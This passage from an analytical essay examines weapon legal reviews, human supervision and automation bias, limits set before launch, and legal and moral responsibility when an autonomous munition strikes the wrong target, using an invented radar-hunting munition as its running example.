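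### Making reviews faster

Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development. They propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, for the companies to consult when they choose. They argue that if review starts only when a weapon is ready to deploy, officials fall behind the technology, and the company has to redo every version built on top of any fault they find.

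An adviser could tell the munition's makers in the first month that their picture library needs civilian trucks, when fixing the gap would cost far less than in the third year. But the company decides when to ask for advice, and it may prefer not to raise the subject if it suspects its classifier confuses trucks with radar vehicles. An adviser who has helped shape a design for two years may also find it hard to reject that design, so a different lawyer should make the final decision, with access to all the test results.

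Under a Pentagon memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should complete their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, ExecutiveGov reports, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face an extensive review. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk.

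Ten days may be enough to review a weapon that shoots small drones over an empty range, especially if the lawyers already know a similar model. The ten days also start only when the lawyers have the information, so the deadline does not shorten the testing. But somebody has to decide whether the information is complete, and the memo makes it uncomfortable to say that it isn't. Officials must record delays and denials that they cannot settle quickly and raise them to higher levels. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a revised version dated 5 November requires them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The revised version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser, and removes a line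 about coordinating a separate fielding review.

Some of these weapons will be autonomous. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases against fast or massed attacks are exempt from the senior officials' approval, so the legal review is one of the few checks on them besides testing. A lawyer with ten days for the review can read the test report, but has little time to find out whether it omitted anything important.

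### What reviews cannot do alone

The ICRC believes that a rigorous review should already lead a state to most of the limits the ICRC recommends. It still wants specific international prohibitions because states review their own weapons and disagree about what existing law requires. One country's lawyers might confine the munition to empty desert while another's approve it for farmland with regular traffic. A shared rule would give both the same limit to apply, though it would not make the classifier more accurate.

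The best argument for relying on reviews is that they can fit the decision to the weapon. A broad prohibition might forbid a well-tested use along with a reckless one. Reviewers can approve a radar-hunting munition for the desert and refuse it for a town, and they can revise the decision when the evidence improves.

That argument is weakest for weapons that attack people. A radar vehicle remains a military object throughout a 10-minute search, but a soldier can be wounded or surrender in seconds, and the law then forbids attacking him. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids leaving no survivors. To clear such a weapon, a lawyer would need evidence that it recognises a man who has dropped his rifle, one too badly hurt to raise his hands, and a civilian carrying a shovel. Tests on posed pictures could not provide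 much assurance of this, so a careful reviewer should refuse to clear it. A prohibition would also bind governments whose reviewers were less careful or had been told to hurry.

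## Can a human supervisor catch what testing missed?

A human supervisor can sometimes catch a mistake that testing missed, if the weapon attacks slowly enough, the radio link holds and the supervisor can recognise the mistake without the machine's help. The invented munition flew out of radio contact, so nobody could have stopped it from attacking the truck. Suppose the army adds a radio link that lets an operator watch the munition's camera feed and abort its dive. The munition is now a human-supervised weapon, but it still attacks unless the operator stops it.

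### Two standards for human involvement

American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. They can make these decisions before launch. In 2018 the US government defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level of involvement can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of the same weapon.

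Many states and campaigners, including Stop Killer Robots, prefer "meaningful human control". Britain's defence ministry also uses that phrase, but says people exercise the control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which sounds much like the American standard. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, says judgment emphasizes a commander's ability to weigh a weapon's merits and limits, while control emphasizes the time and place of a particular operation. He adds that people often use the terms interchangeably and that it is unclear how to measure them.

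No treaty defines meaningful human control. The political theorist Elke Schwarz gives one demanding account in a list that Lushenko quotes when he describes supervised weapons. The right-hand column below draws on her list.

| | Appropriate levels of human judgment | A demanding version of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Build a weapon that allows people to exercise judgment, with an interface that trained operators readily understand | Build a predictable, transparent and reliable weapon that people can stop in time |
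| Commanders | Use the weapon with care, within the law and the rules of engagement | Know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to make a conscious decision about this use |
| Operators | Learn what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions | Train on the weapon and be in a position to intervene |

A commander who understood the munition's weaknesses could meet the American standard and still launch it to search alone for 30 minutes. The standard in the second column forbids this because nobody could intervene. It therefore protects the truck driver more strictly, but it also forbids some launches over empty desert where an operator would have had nothing to correct. "Meaningful" can also be as hard to check as "appropriate", because an operator can formally have control but only two seconds to press the abort button.

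### What has to go right

To save the truck, the operator has to see the picture, recognize the truck, have enough time, have a working link, have the authority to abort, and use that authority. If each of these six steps has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the operator stops only about 53% of wrong attacks (0.9⁶). If each step has a 99% chance, the operator stops about 94%.

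Time is often the supervisor's scarcest resource. If the munition flies at 50 metres per second and flags the truck from 500 metres away, the supervisor has 10 seconds before impact.

| Seconds after the flag | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The munition starts its dive |
| 0.5 | The picture reaches the operator's screen |
| 2.5 | The operator, who was watching another munition, turns to it |
| 5.5 | The operator has a basic grasp of the scene |
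| 7.5 | The operator recognises the truck and decides to abort |
| 8 | The munition passes the last point at which it can pull out of the dive |
| 8.5 | The abort command arrives |
| 10 | The munition hits the truck |

The operator in this example makes no mistake but is still half a second late. If the munition had flagged the truck from 1 kilometre, the average recognition distance in the CSIS study of combat in Ukraine, the command would have arrived with more than nine seconds to spare. Better recognition at long range can therefore improve supervision even if the classifier makes as many mistakes.

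The estimate that people need at least about three seconds for a basic grasp of the scene comes from ARI, an American advocacy group. ARI argues that extra time helps until about seven seconds, and it wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive weapons that cannot wait would be exempt. A five-second pause before the dive would have saved the truck in the table. The delay would also do little harm, because a loitering munition can circle while it waits.

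The five-second minimum has weak support. ARI takes its timings from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a report on aids for identifying friendly forces, and neither task is much like telling a truck from a radar vehicle in a grainy picture. ARI also says that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in 10 seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. Its example is the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. ARI says the crew had less than 10 seconds, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew failed to understand what they saw, and a required minimum time would not have helped them.

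Even a good operator cannot supervise a munition that has lost its communications link, so designers have to choose what it does when the link drops. If it continues its mission, an enemy can end supervision at any time by jamming the link. If it attacks only while it receives a permission signal, a jammer protects every radar within its range. ARI calls jammed communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but concedes that errors are also most dangerous under jamming because nobody can recall the weapon.

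The last two steps depend on the unit. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and how an army evaluates its people determine whether those people treat judgment as a duty or as an obstacle. An operator whose commander counts destroyed radars and asks for an explanation of every abort will hesitate to abort.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias could undermine the second step, understanding. An operator who sees a blurred shape in a box labelled "radar vehicle" may take it for a radar vehicle. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

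Until recently, most evidence came from civilians. In 2024 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

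Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and in most rounds then received advice that was right or wrong at random. When an AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier pictures, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

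The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But a supervisor who hears that a weapon has passed its tests may also be less inclined to question it, and so less likely to catch what testing missed.

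Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials they analysed are about as many as all the cadets' easier trials with AI advice. If the count includes trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, then keeping a correct answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice. The same problem would make the rates of automation bias too low, since people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong advice could not switch to it.

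A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested it in two experiments, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He reports the direction of the effect but not its size, and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

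This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Someone who generally approves fewer of a program's targets will refuse some wrong ones and some right ones, without necessarily noticing any difference between them.

An Australian experiment tested more directly whether AI labels change what people do. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had officer cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. The cadets watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared in them. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. In clear footage, 54 cadets made the right decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones.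 In blurred footage, 27 other cadets did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

The second group made only 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 10 percentage points. The cadets' own perception mattered much more than the labels. For one set of clear clips with wrong labels, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that cadets made the right decision about 94% of the time when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only about 32% of the time when he held an oddly shaped camera. Most cadets would therefore have shot the man with the camera. A correct label made almost no difference. An operator can thus fail to correct a machine without deferring to it, because both may misidentify an unusual object.

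### What the experiments leave out

In all three experiments, harm required a participant to act, by identifying, approving or shooting. The munition, however, strikes if its supervisor does nothing. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could measure only errors of commission. Errors of omission are the main danger with a weapon that dives unless someone stops it, but these studies provide the least evidence about them.

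The participants were also alert, in no danger and busy for only a few minutes. The Australian cadets found the clips slow and the enemy obvious. Real operators may watch a screen for hours, then have seconds to respond while other people and vehicles move through the picture. They may also have to make many more decisions. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. Each participant in the Australian and American experiments made 10 or 12 decisions.

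Laboratory machines also make mistakes more often than a weapon that has passed its tests would. In the West Point experiment the advice was wrong about half the time, and many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one dive in 200 is wrong and an operator watches two dives a day, the operator will see an error about every 100 days. By then, the operator may believe the weapon is always right and be reluctant to abort.

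In October 2023, Lushenko asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers should trust a more precise system more, but Lushenko measured stated trust, so the result does not show whether they would still examine the thousandth image carefully.

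### Nominal or real?

ARI claims that in real operations, human supervisors "on the loop" end up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions. It relies on the Patriot shootdowns, older research on time pressure, and a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who argued that decades of automation in air defence had left operators approving what machines decided. Kahn and colleagues reply that military education can prepare people to use AI well, and they offer the West Point result as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

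That result shows that some people defer much less than others, but it does not establish that training made the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. The cadets differed from the civilians in many ways. They had volunteered for an army, they took the test three years later, and they were better at the task, with 77% right in practice rounds against 52% for the civilians, who could have scored 50% by guessing. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI were the cause.

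The case for better interfaces is somewhat stronger. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best make people think critically about the machine's output and check it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The munition's operator could look at the raw picture and say what it shows before the screen displays the classifier's answer. The screen should also show how many seconds remain to abort. Having the operator identify the picture first takes time, so it suits a munition that can circle and is useless in a 10-second dive.

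The Directive requires an interface that trained operators readily understand, along with training, tactics and doctrine that the department reviews periodically. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that calls for training against automation bias. None of this shows how many errors the operators will catch. An army that wants to rely on them has to test them with planted errors, because real ones are rare. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 1 planted error in 10, the testers need to see them catch 29 in a row. The testers should spread the planted errors over weeks of ordinary exercises, because an operator who expects an error every few minutes will be unusually watchful.

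The tests also have to count good attacks that the operator cancels. Kahn and colleagues regard the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's system had correctly identified the airliner and the crew overrode it. Suppose the munition's operator stops 80% of wrong dives but also 20% of right ones. With the improved classifier, about 95 of every 100 dives in the valley are at radar vehicles. The operator lets 76 of those proceed and cuts the wrong strikes from 5 to 1. With the original classifier, only 32 of 100 dives are right. The same operator lets about 26 of those proceed, along with 14 wrong ones, so more than a third of the strikes would still hit the wrong vehicle.

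A rested operator who has practised spotting planted errors and watches one slow munition over a good link can prevent most of the mistakes of a weapon that was already fairly accurate. But supervision is nominal during fast dives, when links are jammed, and when an operator watches many weapons at once. These are the conditions that lead armies to buy autonomous weapons.

### Limits set before launch

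When nobody can intervene during the attack, commanders can still control the weapon by restricting it beforehand. These restrictions reduce how much testers have to establish, but each has a military disadvantage.

| Limit on the munition | What testers no longer have to show | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: two listed models of radar vehicle | That it can recognise other kinds of target | Attacks on other enemy vehicles that it finds |
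| Area: one stretch of desert | That it works over towns, forests or snow | Radars that have moved elsewhere |
| Duration: 10 minutes | That it behaves well late in a long flight | Much of its chance of finding a radar |
| Number: five attacks, then an inspection | That a shared fault could not cause 200 wrong strikes in one night | Speed and surprise |
| Automatic abort when certain warning signs appear | That it chooses well in those conditions | Attacks that the enemy can cancel by causing them |

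Limits on place and conditions save the most testing. In the earlier example of ten factors with five settings each, if the army fixes four factors, say terrain, season, light and visibility, at one setting each, the number of combinations drops from almost 10 million to 15,625. That is still too many to test in flight, but a test team could simulate every one.

A shorter time limit lowers the risk of a wrong strike per launch, but not per radar destroyed. Suppose a 30-minute search has a 60% chance of finding a radar vehicle. If the chance per minute stays the same, a 10-minute search has about a 26% chance, so the army needs more than twice as many munitions to find the same number of radars. Together, those munitions spend as many minutes over the valley as the 30-minute ones would, and pass as many civilian vehicles. If they pass 2 civilian vehicles a minute and mistake 1 in 2,000 for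 a radar vehicle, the army can expect about one wrong strike for every 30 right ones with either limit. The main benefit of a shorter search is that the reconnaissance is still fresh when the munition attacks.

Limiting the number of attacks works best against common faults. If a new paint pattern makes every munition dive on trucks, an inspection after five strikes will reveal it, and the army can keep the other 195 on the ground. If only 5% of strikes are wrong, there is just a 23% chance that five strikes will include an error. Inspections also slow the attack. If each takes an hour, an army that launches 200 munitions in groups of five needs 40 hours, and the radar crews will have moved long before then.

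Runtime assurance can enforce an automatic abort, which does the supervisor's job for warning signs that engineers can define. The munition might break off if its satellite position jumps, the classifier's confidence falls or the camera detects a person near the target. Testers then have to show that the munition detects these signs and disarms reliably, which is easier than showing that it always chooses well. But an enemy who learns the rules can trigger an abort to protect its radars, for example by jamming satellite signals or by keeping civilians beside them, which is a war crime. The abort also doesn't help when the munition misidentifies an object with high confidence, as it did with the truck.

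With all five limits, the munition resembles the radar-seeking missile the army already owns, except that it can also find a radar that is not transmitting. Commanders must decide whether that ability is worth the extra testing. Once the war begins, they will be tempted to loosen the limits one at a time.

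## Who answers when the weapon kills the wrong people?

If the hypothetical munition kills the driver of the truck, the state whose army launched it is the party most likely to be legally responsible, although his family may find no court that can make that state pay. Convicting an individual of a war crime is much harder unless that person knew of the danger and went ahead. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody deserves blame for certain killings by autonomous weapons.

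### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" while writing about lifts, a robot dog and a vehicle on Mars. He begins with the usual division of responsibility for machines, in which the manufacturer specifies what a machine will do and an operator who uses it accordingly is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Both rules depend on control. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the facts surrounding their action and can choose freely among alternatives.

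His Mars vehicle records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, uses those records to pick a route, and falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, carried this reasoning into war. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

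1. People are responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, neither its makers nor its users have enough control or foresight.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish or reward it.
4. So nobody is responsible for the choice.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
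6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way people would regret if the offender turned out to be innocent. In his view, a machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would gain nothing. He defends the fifth step as the least respect an army owes its enemies, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why.

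The second premise is the doubtful one for a weapon like the munition. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomy" means only that a weapon sometimes kills people its users did not intend to kill, it resembles long-range artillery, and the officer who orders its use remains responsible. His argument applies only to a machine that chooses for reasons of its own, and Matthias's only to one that keeps changing its rules as it works. The munition does neither. Its engineers froze the classifier before the trials, so testers could measure how often it mistakes a truck for a radar vehicle, even though nobody could foresee which truck the munition would hit.

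Responsibility is also hard to assign in practice, because a dozen people each contributed to the strike and the one who pressed the button may have known the least.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Everyone who designed, approved or launched the munition helped to cause the driver's death. But causing a death is not enough for criminal guilt, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. The prosecutor also has to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard when the weapon behaves unpredictably.

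*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) traces the requirement to the word "wilfully", which the treaties use for many war crimes. The Red Cross commentary on the Additional Protocols counts recklessness as wilful, and defines it as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, where someone acts without thinking about the consequences, but says that failing to take precautions should at least lead to disciplinary action.

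| What the person who ordered the launch knew | State of mind | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| The munition would hit civilian trucks, and that was the aim | Intent | Yes |
| Most attacks in this valley would probably hit the wrong vehicle | Recklessness, perhaps knowledge | Disputed |
| Nothing about the error rate, having never opened the test report | Negligence | Usually not |
| The munition had done well in thorough tests in similar conditions | Honest mistake | No |

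International courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crimes conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. A person can meet this requirement by being aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and the court's judges have mostly read those words as ruling out recklessness.

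That phrase is hard to apply to test statistics. With the munition's original classifier, about two in three attacks in the valley would hit the wrong vehicle. A commander who orders one attack therefore knows that a mistake is likely but not certain. Over ten attacks, the chance of avoiding any mistake is only about 1 in 80,000, so a prosecutor could argue that a commander who ordered all ten knew mistakes would occur in the ordinary course of events.

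The same reasoning would apply to an army that used the improved classifier, which makes the wrong choice in about 5% of attacks. In 200 attacks, that army should expect about ten wrong strikes and has almost no chance of making none. Few people would call its commander a war criminal on that ground alone, because some errors are just as certain in any long campaign with ordinary weapons. A sensible court would also consider the share of attacks that go wrong and whether the army had a safer way to destroy the radars.

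### Command responsibility fits soldiers

The doctrine of command responsibility is meant for officers who ignore their subordinates' crimes. An officer can be guilty of a crime that a subordinate committed if the officer had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Crootof argues that command responsibility fails if a machine takes the subordinate's place. There has to be a crime for the officer to prevent or punish, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intent. Command responsibility also requires effective control, which includes the power to punish and the power to prevent. Punishing a munition makes no sense, and the army loses the power to prevent what it does once it flies out of radio contact.

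On the knowledge requirement, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that commanders have "reason to know" only when they receive information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof quotes campaigners who asked whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. An unlawful act by one copy of the munition should put the commander on notice about every copy, because they all share the same classifier and its faults.

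The doctrine still applies to the people who launch the weapon. If an operator deliberately sends the munition after civilian trucks, and a colonel learns of it and does nothing, the colonel can be guilty under the doctrine. A colonel who orders a criminal launch is directly responsible, so the doctrine isn't needed.

Some lawyers want to go further and punish negligence. Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would answer for objectively foreseeable failures in its review. Crootof opposes this. She argues that lethal accidents are common in war, so if negligence were enough for a war crime, every commander would be a war criminal, prosecutors would seem to choose their cases for political reasons, and the label would lose its force.

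Her warning is persuasive for split-second decisions under fire, but less so for an official who takes several months to approve a weapon and has the test report to consult. As she acknowledges, American military law already punishes killing by culpable negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognize war crimes committed through negligence. A rule limited to gross failures in approving weapons would apply to far fewer people than she fears. Its supporters would still have to explain why an official who negligently approved a faulty artillery fuse should escape punishment.

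### From the operator to the programmer

If the operator kept to the approved area, time limit and type of target, and the commander had said the road was empty, the operator bears little blame. An operator who saw traffic in the reconnaissance pictures and kept quiet is more to blame.

The commander's decisions matter more, because the commander chose the valley and could find out how many civilian vehicles used it. If officials had approved the munition only for empty desert, a commander who sent it over farmland anyway would be the easiest person to blame. That commander could face a court martial for disobeying the restriction, even if no court would call the strike a war crime.

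The officials who approved the munition deliberately accepted some rate of wrong strikes. If the driver's death falls within that rate, they chose a policy under which somebody like him was likely to die. They owe the public a defence of that policy, but their conduct was far from criminal if the evidence was good and the military need was real.

A tester who reports that the weapon was not tested in smoke has done the job properly, even if smoke later causes it to hit the wrong target. A tester who deletes failed trials has deceived everyone who relied on the report, but probably did not want anyone to die, so a fraud charge is more realistic than a war-crimes charge.

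The fault may have begun when the programmer's team chose training pictures in which most of the radar vehicles stood on concrete, which looks like an honest mistake. War-crimes law also covers only conduct connected with an armed conflict, and the team may have finished its work years before the war began.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that opacity and unpredictability would make it difficult to hold individual operators or developers accountable. Part of that difficulty is finding out who did what, which depends on the army's records. Crootof thinks courts can handle this part, since they regularly decide which of several people was at fault. But even a court with all the facts cannot convict anyone if nobody was sufficiently at fault.

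### How test results move the blame

Sparrow accepts that if manufacturers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who still send it into battle. By the same logic, anyone who hides such a limitation should remain responsible. Who looks most to blame for the strike on the truck therefore depends on what the tests had found and who had been told.

| State of the evidence before the launch | Who has most to answer for |
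|---|---|
| Tests showed that the classifier flags 1 civilian vehicle in 50, and the commander knew | The commander who used it over traffic, and any official who allowed that |
| The company found that smoke confuses the classifier and hid the result | The company and the people who hid it |
| Nobody had tested the munition in smoke, and the report said so | Whoever permitted or ordered its use in smoke |
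| Nobody had tested it in smoke, and the report did not mention smoke | The testers, and the officials who accepted the report |
| It had done well in thorough tests in the same conditions | Perhaps nobody |

A person may thus be held responsible for what a weapon does in an untested condition only if they had a warning. But *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), argues that accidents with AI agents, including autonomous weapons, are now so well known that a user ought to expect them. In civil negligence law, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it will happen. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk, so the user cannot use it as a defence.

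This is a good answer to the gap argument's claim about foresight, at least for compensation and moral blame. The commander could foresee that the munition might hit a truck without foreseeing this particular truck. It helps a criminal prosecutor much less, because a prosecutor usually has to show what the accused actually knew rather than what they ought to have known.

The criminal standard also discourages testing. If courts punish people only for risks they knew about, an army that cancels its smoke trials leaves its commanders safer from prosecution than one that runs them and records the failures. The Rome Statute partly corrects this through command responsibility, which covers military commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes, but it applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime. A state that wants honest testing has to penalize the failure to test in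 another way, such as through military discipline or by making itself pay for wrong strikes whatever its officers knew.

### Suing the company

Injury law does not generally require criminal intent, as the law blog Rethinking SLIC notes in a discussion of corporate liability. In many countries an injured person can sue a manufacturer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The driver's family might claim that this particular munition had a badly fitted lens (a manufacturing defect), that the whole model confuses trucks with radar vehicles (a design defect), or that the company gave the army no warning about concrete. Under strict product liability, the family would have to show that the defect caused the death, but not that the company was careless.

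In the United States such a claim would probably fail. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

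Suppose the army's specification required the classifier to recognise 95 of every 100 radar vehicles and had no requirement about trucks. A company that met the specification and told the army what it knew about trucks could use this "government contractor defence". A company that hid the bad results would lose it. The defence therefore gives companies a reason to be candid with the army, but no reason to fix a fault the army has accepted.

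Learned software may weaken the defence. Government engineers can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody wrote down the rule the classifier uses to tell a truck from a radar vehicle. The family's lawyers could therefore argue that the government never approved a precise specification for the part that failed. The company would answer that the government approved the required error rate and the test plan.

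Lawsuits over combat deaths face a second barrier in American courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iran Air airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the passengers sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, reasoning that American law does not allow suits over wartime combat. That ruling would also be an obstacle for the driver's family.

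### Why the state can be responsible without guilt

In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence*, Zigane (2026) asks which state is accountable, for what, and to whom. The first question is simple to answer for the munition, because armed forces are organs of their state. International law therefore treats what they do as the state's own conduct, even if a soldier exceeded orders.

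A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, in principle regardless of whether any individual is guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that artificial intelligence creates no special gap in state responsibility, because a commander always decides to use the weapon and that decision counts as the state's.

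Establishing what someone must answer for is harder, because the strike has to be a breach. Pacholska invents a case to test this. A system guarding an army base detects villagers approaching at night. They are fleeing an attack and carry machetes for protection, and they ignore the warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without any such check.

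The same villagers die in both versions. In the first, she thinks it is defensible to say that the state broke no rule, because the commander did everything feasible to verify the target and made an honest and reasonable mistake. In the second, she finds a breach because nobody checked, although somebody could have.

Lawyers disagree about the first version. Some read the ban on attacking civilians as purely objective, so even a reasonable mistake breaks it. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite reading, under which a reasonable mistake does not break the ban, in a 2005 award by the commission that settled war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a 2017 British ruling, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. On that reading, the state owes nothing for the truck if the army took every feasible precaution. It probably owes reparation if the army could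 have confirmed the target with another drone and did not.

The state also cannot easily call the strike a technical fault. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually excuses a state, whereas a design failure that the legal review overlooked may not. The excuse would be plausible if the engine had failed and the munition had fallen on the truck, but the strike resulted from how the classifier had been trained, not from a breakdown.

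### What the driver's family can claim

A state responsible for the harm must make full reparation, and if it cannot restore what it destroyed, it should pay compensation. But it traditionally owes that duty to another state. The driver's government can press the claim or trade it for something else it wants more, and only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice. In a civil war, there may be no other government to press the claim.

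The family could sue in the attacking state themselves, but rules like the American bar on claims arising from combat may stop them. Courts in their own country would usually have to respect the attacking state's immunity. The International Criminal Court can order reparations only against a person it has convicted, so the family would get nothing there if nobody was guilty of a crime.

In 1996, eight years after the Iran Air shootdown, the United States settled Iran's lawsuit at the International Court of Justice for $61.8 million. Crootof notes that the United States never admitted fault and that the navy never publicly punished anyone aboard the ship. The passengers' relatives had a government willing to spend years on a lawsuit, which the truck driver's family might not have.

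Most payments are smaller and voluntary. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007, according to a newspaper report that Crootof cites. Armies make these *ex gratia* payments after both lawful and unlawful strikes, without accepting legal responsibility. The family therefore gets money only if the army decides to offer it, and gets no finding about whether the launch was wrong.

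### Responsibility for the decision to use it

The simplest reply to the gap argument is that people answer for choosing to use a weapon whose behavior is uncertain. *Warfare*, a short 2026 overview of lethal autonomous weapons, suggests that a human operator who decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for guilt than the weapon itself. It concedes that the blame can seem unfair if the machine then does something unpredictable.

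In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend a version of this reply by using one of Sparrow's own comparisons against him. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is wrong in itself.

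On this reply, someone is morally to blame whenever the decision to use the weapon was reckless or careless. That covers the commander who sent the munition over a busy road, and also strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia, where people chose a petrol station as the place to attack. But the reply doesn't identify anyone to blame when the decision was reasonable. If the munition had passed thorough tests, the road had been empty an hour earlier and the radar was guiding missiles at a city, launching the munition may have been right even though the driver died.

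Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, and propose appointing that person in advance. Someone of sufficiently high standing would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. If a strike killed the wrong people, a general who had signed would have to explain it and might lose the post, so the victims' families would at least know whom to ask. The general would also have a strong reason to read the test report before signing. But no fair court would imprison the general for a crime nobody committed, because volunteering for blame does not make a person guilty.

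### Tolerance levels

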